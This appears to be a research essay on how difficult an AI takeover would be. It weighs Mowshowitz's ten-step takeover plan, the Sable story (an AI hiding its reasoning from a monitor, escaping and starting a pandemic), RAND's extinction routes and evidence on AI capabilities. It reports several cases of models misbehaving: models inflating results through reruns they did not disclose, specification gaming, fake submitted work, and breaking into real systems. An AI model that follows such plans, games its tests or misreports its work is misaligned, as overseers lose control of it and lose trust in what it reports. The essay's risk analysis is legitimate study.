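Drexler is more optimistic than titotal but more cautious than Yudkowsky about what remains to be done. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), with Amodei as one of the interviewers, he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build them in that time. He described a gradual path from soft machines made of biological molecules, which are difficult to design but relatively simple to make, to hard, dry machines, which are simple to design but which nobody can make yet.

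AI has since removed much of the difficulty at the soft end. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, which cites research from 2024, Drexler writes that the old obstacle of protein design "has melted away", but that the chain of needed developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work goes, which supports the case for quick construction. But by his earlier description, the hard machines need a breakthrough in fabrication more than in design. He now considers advanced nanotechnology less important than it might seem, because he expects AI to have broadly similar effects through ordinary advances in robotics and research.

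### What a better estimate would contain

Epoch AI argues that people have thought a lot about how good AIs might become, but not about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes that researchers define one technology precisely and estimate how long AIs would take to develop it, stating their assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they can control. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design of a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that the system could double in size within weeks.

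A simple first estimate for nanotechnology could assume that the work has *s* stages, that each stage needs *n* rounds of experiments done one after another, and that each round takes time *t*. The project then takes at least *s* × *n* × *t*, however fast the AI thinks. With ten stages, twenty rounds per stage and a week per round, the minimum is 200 weeks, or nearly four years. If better reasoning halved the number of rounds and an automated laboratory finished each one in a day, the minimum would be 100 days, plus the time needed to build the laboratory. These numbers are invented. Yudkowsky and Soares expect *n* to be small because a superintelligence would learn so much from each round, while titotal expects *t* to stay large because people have to do the work.

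Epoch AI applies the lower-bound argument to estimates of what expert-level AIs could build. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too, even if nobody can predict how. This bound includes the work of building the machines, which calculations about the finished product leave out. If the estimate showed that expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but anyone who expected that would need to say which further abilities would make the difference.

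## Checking an imagined takeover plan step by step

An AI might not need nanomachines to take over. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, tried to show that a superintelligence could do it with ordinary technology and a plan that anyone can understand. He was tired of people who demanded to know exactly how an AI would take over, then decided there was nothing to worry about when they heard the word "nanotechnology".

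Mowshowitz's thought experiment begins with an AI that is already loose on the internet and wants everyone dead. It has every skill that people have displayed online, thinks much faster than they do, and can copy itself onto any computers it obtains. He excludes the abilities that sceptics find hardest to believe, so the AI can't improve its own design, do new science, invent new technology or control minds. He asks only what would happen next, not whether anyone will build such a system.

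### Ten ordinary steps

In general terms, the plan goes like this:

1. The AI acquires money and other resources.
2. It gets people to work for it, for pay or for other reasons.
3. It uses them to get things done in the physical world.
4. It stops other superintelligences from existing.
5. It accumulates more power.
6. It repeats these steps as often as it needs to.
7. People notice, but do not shut it down.
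8. The people working for it take control.
9. It automates the infrastructure it depends on.
10. It kills everyone.

Mowshowitz thinks the fourth step matters most, because rival AIs could otherwise fight back. He is also very confident about the seventh. He expects people to argue about whether the AI is dangerous while companies that profit from it defend it. Even if people agreed to switch it off, he doubts they could find and switch off every copy.

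Several of these steps are results rather than actions. "It accumulates more power" is a bit like "score more goals than the other team". Nobody can object to it as a plan for winning, but it leaves out how. Because the step is so vague, it succeeds if any way of doing it works. But critics have nothing definite to test, and the people who answered Mowshowitz's questions had to imagine the details themselves.

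People may understand a plan that they could not carry out. Mowshowitz's plan relies on an agent that can copy itself and think very fast. No human team has these abilities, so there is no human success rate to use as a lower bound, and we would have to estimate the AI's chance of success directly.

### What the poll measured

Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers whether each step would work, assuming the earlier ones had. They could answer that the step had a better than 90% chance of working, that it would probably work or that it probably wouldn't, or they could just view the results. On stopping rival AIs, 43.7% thought the AI would probably succeed and 48.6% thought it would probably fail. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured and 49.1% did not.

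More people skipped the final question, which exaggerates the difference. Among those who gave an opinion, 47% thought the AI would stop its rivals and 41% thought it would succeed overall. Mowshowitz concluded that only the fourth step was a real obstacle on its own, and that mostly the same 30% or so of respondents rejected each of the last five. This is plausible, but he inferred it from the totals, because his polls did not let him match one person's answers across questions.

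Some respondents seem to have rejected the scenario rather than the step. About a third thought humans would survive the tenth step, even though by then the AI controlled the world, had automated everything it needed and wanted them dead. Others doubted that the AI could make money.

The answers can't be turned into odds either. Two people could choose the same answer for all ten steps, even if one gives each step a 91% chance and the other gives each 99.9%. The first should then give the whole plan a 39% chance, and the second should give it 99%.

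The larger problem is that a poll measures opinion. Mowshowitz's respondents had chosen to follow a writer on AI risk, and he said his samples were unusual and biased. But even a representative sample would have shown only what the public believes, not whether those beliefs are correct.

Asking experts would be of limited help. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that the figures insiders quote are best guesses. Even good forecasters can miss large changes in AI. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a panel of good forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of 2026. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann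 hypothesis, which is one of those problems. One such miss doesn't discredit a 10% forecast, and we can check how often forecasters are right over many questions, but nobody has a track record on AI takeovers.

### Multiplying steps and counting alternatives

Sceptics often multiply the probabilities of the assumptions that a catastrophe depends on. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), which discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the reasonable case against worrying as a chain of such assumptions, each of which may fail or take a very long time to come true. Alexander thinks it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of catastrophe in the next decade below 5% to 10%. Believers instead count alternatives, and argue that an AI with many possible plans needs only one to work. Both calculations can be badly wrong if the probabilities are not independent.

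Suppose a plan has ten steps, and there is a 70% chance that a superintelligence could outwit human institutions in general. Each step is 98% likely to work if it could, and only 30% likely if it couldn't. Averaging over the two possibilities gives each step about a 78% chance, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 8% for the whole plan. But the plan's true chance is 57%, because an AI good enough to get through the first few steps will probably get through the rest.

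To avoid this mistake, we have to multiply each step's chance *given that the earlier steps worked*. An AI that had already succeeded nine times would almost certainly be the kind that can outwit institutions, so its chance at the tenth step would be 98%, not 78%. Success can also make later steps harder, because a rich and powerful AI is easier to notice and more people have a reason to oppose it. In that case, multiplying the averages would make the plan look better than it is.

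Alternative plans have the same problem in reverse. If an AI has ten plans, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance that at least one works is 65%. In this table, the plans share an obstacle that would defeat all of them, such as the need to keep computers running without human help, but each plan still has a 10% chance overall in every row.

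| Chance that the shared obstacle defeats every plan | Chance that each plan works otherwise | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

A long list of takeover plans is much less impressive if they all depend on the same thing, because they could then all fail for the same reason.

Even the 65% chance requires that the AI can try all ten plans or tell in advance which one will work. If people would shut it down after one failed attempt, and it can't tell which plans are more likely to work, its chance of success is 10%, however many plans it has thought of.

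### If the plan would work, why has nobody done it?

People told Mowshowitz that if humans could do these things but don't, an AI couldn't do them either. He rejected that conclusion, but the modern world seems so vulnerable to him that he finds it puzzling that people don't exploit its weaknesses far more often.

He gives several reasons why they don't. Most people lack the skill to carry out such plans and cannot get large groups to cooperate reliably. One person has limited time and attention, which he calls bandwidth. Anyone who tries and fails can expect retaliation. Most people would gain little they want even if they succeeded, and they wouldn't enjoy the work.

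Lack of reward can't explain much of why no one has taken over the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to rule it, that would be more than 8,000 people. Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain it either, because soldiers have attempted hundreds of coups at the risk of prison or execution. An AI might have more to fear than those soldiers if its developer could delete it, or less if it had copies on computers all over the world.

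Bandwidth and coordination are better explanations, and they are partly the same problem. A ruler has limited time and must delegate to people who have their own aims. An AI could delegate to copies of itself, and Mowshowitz argues that even a single copy would be fast enough to do the work of hundreds or thousands of bosses. But human organisations have already overcome much of this difficulty, and an attacker with better coordination would still face opponents. Germany in 1940 could direct the work of millions of people, and it lost to other countries that could do the same.

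How much we can learn from the lack of any human success depends on how many people have seriously tried. If a thousand independent groups had tried the plan and all had failed, its chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.3%. If only ten had tried, the chance could be as high as 26%, since a plan with those odds would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Nobody has tried Mowshowitz's exact plan, because nobody has been able to copy themselves.

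This answers the objection to the plan, but every reason Mowshowitz gives for why people haven't carried it out is also a reason to think they would very probably fail if they tried. The lower bound based on their chance of success is then close to zero. To conclude that an AI would win, he has to show that its advantages are large enough to make up the difference, which is a much bigger claim than that it could match people. He admits that his explanations for human restraint "should only go so far". One reader replied that if a view of the world can't explain why such things are rare, we should be cautious about whatever else we infer from it.

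### The Sable story and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable connects most of Mowshowitz's steps in a plot. Sable becomes cleverer the more chips it runs on, and Galvanic, the company that built it, sets it to work on hard mathematics. A smaller AI watches its reasoning, but Sable develops a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise. Sable then passes its aims on to the version that Galvanic releases to customers. Some copies escape and collect money, computers and human helpers while holding back rival AI companies.

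Sable can't kill everyone yet because people maintain its data centres, so it starts a pandemic instead. Humanity then hands over enormous amounts of computing power to find treatments, and puts barely monitored AI to work throughout the economy. Sable eventually becomes a full superintelligence and no longer needs people. Unlike Mowshowitz's AI, it has new technology to help it.

Alexander disliked the story, though he thinks AI could well be dangerous. He called Sable's method of improving by using more chips a deus ex machina. He saw it as an extra assumption, though not an especially implausible one, that happens to produce the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate worriers do not. He also thought the escapes and secret computers were unnecessary, because each twist gives readers another chance to say the story sounds crazy.

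He preferred *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that he had helped with. In it, people gradually hand control of the economy to a misaligned AI because it makes economic sense. If he is right, a real AI might not have to overcome most of Sable's difficulties, so they are a poor guide to how hard a takeover would be. But his version relies instead on a prediction that people will keep giving the AI more power until it is too late to take it back.

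Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, drew the opposite lesson from the same obstacles, which is that people could have stopped Sable at each one. For example, Galvanic could have treated the strange new way of thinking as a warning or made its model harder to steal, and laboratories could have improved their security. This is a good objection to the particular story, but it counts against the general claim only if the same precautions would also block the other routes.

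Kraus also complained that the world around Sable does not adapt to advances in AI. By the time its training ends, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI regulations. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. The online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defend Galvanic's carelessness as partly realistic, but offer only "We can hope so" on whether the world would be better prepared if events started later.

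In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a look back at the year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, quickly reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI partly admitted this at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse than its first announcements implied. So months before a real AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, people knew that AI agents had attacked companies, as Kraus would have expected. But it took them most of the summer to find out, which makes Galvanic's world look less far-fetched than it did in 2025.

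The comparison with Sable is limited because Sable can do more than prove theorems. Williams suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding, and Sable has to organise far more than a wedding.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that scenarios like *AI 2027* devote tens of thousands of words to computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. Kaveh, a physicist, argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being caught. The complaint about missing detail is fair. The argument about time is strong against a takeover by 2030, the date in the scenario, but weaker against an AI that first gains secure control and can then take as long as it likes.

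### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, analysed the problem without using a story. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the 2025 study he led with an engineer and a mathematician. The three were sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, and they defined success as the death of every human.

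The team examined whether nuclear war, disease and climate change could each kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and spread out.

The team found disease harder to dismiss and considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but an AI could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable by having industry produce much more powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale, if nobody stopped it.

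Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things on any of these routes. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. If it lacked any one, it would fail. The team thought that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

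Two of the three threats turned out to be possible but very difficult routes to extinction, and Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. The original hypothesis survives mainly because it includes the word "conclusively", a standard that no imagined scenario is likely to meet. The four requirements are more useful than the hypothesis because all of the routes share them. Failing to meet one would block every route, so having three routes is little better than having one.

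Killing the last survivors is the hardest step for RAND's AI, which has to reach them while society is collapsing around it. Mowshowitz considers this step a formality, because his AI already rules the world by then. But a takeover doesn't require killing everyone, or even most people. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of 9 million, surrendered within a day. An AI that could not exterminate humanity might still be able to make it surrender, so RAND's doubts about extinction are weak evidence against a takeover.

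The study also covers only threats that people already recognise. A superintelligence might find others, so the study can't set a maximum on what one could do. It doesn't set a minimum either, because the team described what an AI would need but did not show that any AI, or any group of humans, could get it.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but can make it sound more likely. "An AI starts a pandemic, makes people depend on it and then takes over" can't be more likely than the same story without the pandemic. It may seem more likely, though, because the pandemic explains why people would come to depend on the AI.

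In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect in professional forecasters. They asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* suspend relations with the United States. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

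Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of this gap between what sounds likely and what is likely when they slowed down Sable's rise. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they remark that readers would not have believed in a company that won a military contract while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler, as happened to xAI. They were right about readers, but the slower story has more steps that could fail. If it convinces someone who would have rejected the shorter version, the storytelling is what persuaded them.

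People can come to treat a vivid scenario as evidence. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes this happening for thirty years in American debates about cyberattacks. Serious people rehearse for a disaster, the news media report the rehearsal as a sign of the threat, and others worry because serious people are worried. Mowshowitz noticed that a scenario can also make a threat seem too small. By limiting his AI to a simple plan, he encouraged people to imagine a film in which the human underdogs find a way to win.

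Leaving out the detail would not solve the problem, because detail also lets people find mistakes. RAND's team had named a weapon, so they could count the warheads and show that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Nobody can check a step like "it accumulates more power" in this way.

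## Checking whether AI matches people at what the plan requires

To check the matching premise, we have to break the reference plan into tasks small enough to test, such as drafting a contract or changing a stranger's mind, because "accumulating more power" is too broad to test. For each task, we need a study in which an AI and skilled people attempted something similar under similar conditions. The best humans are the safest standard, because an AI that matches them also matches whoever would have carried out the plan. That standard may be too strict, though. If the plan worked with mediocre negotiators, the AI only has to negotiate as well as they did.

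It is hard to test an AI under conditions like those of a real takeover plan. Most tests last minutes or hours, have no consequences for the AI if it fails, and involve nobody trying to stop it. A takeover plan might take years, and one failure could end it.

Resources need a separate list from skills, because an AI can acquire a skill through training but has to get a resource from someone who already has it. Pizarro, for example, had to be good at fighting and deception, but he also had soldiers, horses and a licence from the Spanish crown.

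### Whether intelligence brings power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power depends much more on authority and trust than on reasoning. He points out that his own earlier definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks Donald Trump is powerful because the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, gives him a great deal of authority.

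Patel also thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Developers currently make AI smarter by training it on particular kinds of valuable work, such as coding, and he doubts this training has much to do with power. He doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives.

Patel's argument resembles the distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw between capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*. They attribute human power to the use of tools, not to raw intelligence, and consider "superintelligence" an incoherent idea once we separate capability from power. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

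Patel's examples all come from the narrow range of human intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to salary, but hardly anyone of average height becomes a professional. Similarly, differences in reasoning might matter little among politicians but a great deal between people and something far outside the human range. This shows only that Patel's evidence is weak, not that reasoning brings power. Either way, authority can count as one of the resources on the lower-bound argument's list, and Patel gives a good reason to expect it to be the hardest for an AI to obtain.

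One reply is that gaining authority takes cognitive skill. Stalin, for example, had to judge whom to trust, whom to promote and when to attack a rival. This is an answer to people who think intelligence means only talent for subjects like physics, but it doesn't show that current training methods produce political skill, which is an empirical question.

An AI could also work through people who already hold authority. After President Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in 1919, his wife Edith decided which matters reached him, although she held no office. An AI that summarises a minister's papers and drafts the replies would have some of the same influence. But Edith Wilson's influence depended on her husband's trust and ended when he left office, so a plan of this kind needs an official who trusts the AI, keeps listening to it and stays in office.

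Patel largely accepts the third reply. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the world. A commenter on his essay goes further and imagines thousands of cooperating copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense. Firms can become very rich without anyone granting them authority, so this route avoids much of Patel's objection. But firms rely on courts to enforce contracts and on governments to protect property. Automated firms would have to become strong enough to do without this protection, or influential enough that no government would withdraw it.

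### Mathematics and research

AI most clearly equals or exceeds the best people in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one example. In October, OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

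AI has also improved quickly on set problems. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

These results show that AI can do more than recombine what experts already know. They are much weaker evidence about a takeover, because few of the tasks in any reference plan resemble proving a theorem. A mathematician, or often a computer, can also check a finished proof line by line, so an AI can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the good one. This method doesn't work for judging whether a general will keep a promise, because nobody can check the answer in the same way.

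Research that depends on experiments is closer to what a plan might need, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI. Epoch AI compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

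On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for its method slowing training and excluded improvements that came from breaking the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results, but Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

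Two newer models had evidently learned about the human method in training but still failed to match it. So part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, not only coming up with one.

The human paper is a demanding standard because it reports a success. Many capable researchers with the same budget would have found nothing worth publishing, and Owen and Bye did not test any such researchers. Their result therefore shows that the models fell well short of one good piece of human research, but not whether they fell short of a typical researcher.

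Models do better when they only have to improve a number. A forum post, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, describes an attempt to beat the human speed record for training a small image-recognition program. Fable reduced the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, but it broke the spirit of the rules, and people had to regrade much of its work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation group METR, people used one of two models to speed up a training program. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

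The inflated write-ups could matter for a takeover plan, because an AI that delegates work to copies of itself has to know which steps have succeeded. If the copies report success when they have only been lucky, the AI could begin the next step too early. Human conspirators make this mistake too, so it weakens the matching premise only if AIs make it more often.

### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

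The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, and their gap with the AI narrowed to 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

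The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Messages with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

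This counts against part of Patel's argument. The AIs were general-purpose models instructed to persuade, and they outdid specialists at a skill much closer to politics than coding is. Training that makes a model broadly useful evidently also makes it good at written argument.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of this group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

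Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a monthly basic income by about 1 percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert version rarely got a chance to argue. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of users.

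The two studies have consistent results on skill. An AI can change more minds than an expert when it has a willing listener and a quarter of an hour. The covert chatbot lacked opportunity, which belongs on the list of resources. An AI employed as an adviser would have more opportunity because people would ask for its opinion, but one that had to avoid suspicion while steering people towards a subject they never raised would be in the same position as the covert chatbot.

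The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A short-lived effect is probably enough for a plan that needs one vote or one payment, but not for one that needs a helper to stay loyal for a year.

Neither study asked anyone to take a serious risk. A reference plan modelled on a coup needs officers who will risk prison, which is a much larger request than giving away 21 pence of a bonus. The plan may also require talking to them face to face, because people who are about to risk their careers will probably want to meet whoever is asking. The matching premise therefore has strong support for persuasion in short written conversations, but very little for persuasion in the long relationships that conspirators depend on.

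### Paid work and physical work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a freelance job from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. One project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold.

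The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If AI keeps improving at this rate, any statement about what it can't do at work may be out of date within months.

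A score of 41.3% is still far from matching professionals. If a plan needed five such jobs, and each had an independent 41.3% chance of success, all five would succeed only 1.2% of the time. Three attempts at each job would raise that to 32% if failures were random and the AI could recognise a good result. But a model that fails a job once may fail it every time, and 新智元 reported that AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold when they replaced human judges. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself.

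Epoch AI had a similar experience when it tried to give models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models, including these two successors. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, although the same generation of models can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

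A low score can reflect how an AI was tested rather than what it can do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games, with the official set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the model scored 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings that its ordinary products already use, one of which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. A defender who relies on an AI being weak at some step should therefore check that it is still weak under a different set-up.

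Companies learned about another skill, breaking into computer systems, by accident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Because the targets were real, these incidents are better evidence of skill at intrusion than a score on an exercise. However, nobody compared the models with the best human intruders. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so those cases also provide little evidence about whether a model could stay hidden from people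 looking for it.

AI is weakest at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then ten scored attempts in unfamiliar rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 scored attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine.

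Real robots are harder still. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. If progress continued at the pace of the last three months, the success rate would reach about nine in ten within a year. At the slower pace of the last two years, it would reach about one in four. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, so the slower forecast deserves at least as much weight.

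Playground's comparison of robot control with coding bears on Patel's claim that training on coding doesn't build power. Among 21 language models, the better coders were usually better at controlling robots, because they control robots by writing code. But the newest leading models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for it. So some skills improve with coding, and developers can train for others once they are worth paying for. Many skills politicians use, such as negotiating and managing people, are worth a lot to businesses.

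### How uneven capability changes the bound

An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't load a washing machine has uneven capability: it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. There is then no single date on which the matching premise becomes true, because each plan has its own. Let *t*(*k*) be the date on which AI first matches the best humans at skill *k*. If a plan *R* needs several skills, the premise certainly holds from the latest of their dates:

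*T*(*R*) = the largest *t*(*k*) among the skills that *R* needs

It may hold earlier if the AI's strengths make up for its weaknesses. On any given date, the bound is the humans' chance of success with the best plan whose date has passed. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes the AI has whatever resources each plan requires.

| Skills the plan needs | Date AI matches people at all of them | Humans' chance with the plan |
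|---|---|---|
| Research and writing | 2027 | 0.001 |
| Those, plus keeping people's trust for years | 2030 | 0.02 |
| All of those, plus skilled physical work | 2034 | 0.05 |

The bound would be 0.001 from 2027, 0.02 from 2030 and 0.05 from 2034. Someone who waited until AI could do everything would overlook the bound for seven years. Someone impressed by the mathematics might apply the 2034 figure in 2027.

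An AI would look for plans that avoid its weaknesses. It could hire people to load washing machines, for example, and would then need money and persuasion instead of the physical skill. A sceptic who points to something AI does badly would therefore also have to show that every plan with a reasonable chance of success needs that skill, and that the AI could not get it from anyone else. A believer has the easier task of finding one plan that doesn't need the skill, but still has to show that the plan would work.

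The length of the gaps between the dates depends on how fast AI improves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update's forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the new forecasts are right, the seven years in the example could shrink to months, and the order in which AI acquires the skills would hardly matter.

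The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading developer. The weak results Owen and Bye found are reason for doubt, because an AI that can't match a good human idea may speed up research without being able to take it over. But the models that had to invent the method unaided were out of date when the test appeared in October, and scores on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to choose a figure outside the wide range of 35% to 65%.

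The forecast also covers only how well AI performs tasks. By the start of 2028, an AI might be better than any general at planning a campaign and better than any minister at writing a speech, yet have no troops and no vote in cabinet. How soon it obtained them would depend partly on people's decisions. Governments and companies could give AI authority long before it matched people at everything, or still withhold it long afterwards.

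## Allowing for human defenders, rival AIs and luck

A plan's chance of success depends on the opposition as well as on who carries it out. Suppose a takeover plan works 60% of the time against defenders who have never thought of it, but only 5% of the time against those who have prepared for it. An AI that can't tell whether anyone has prepared can count on only a 5% chance of success.

Game theory has a standard way to calculate what a player can count on. For each plan, find the defence that works best against it and note the plan's chance of success against that defence. The highest of these chances is the AI's guaranteed bound:

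guaranteed bound = the largest, over all plans, of (the smallest, over all defences, of the chance of success)

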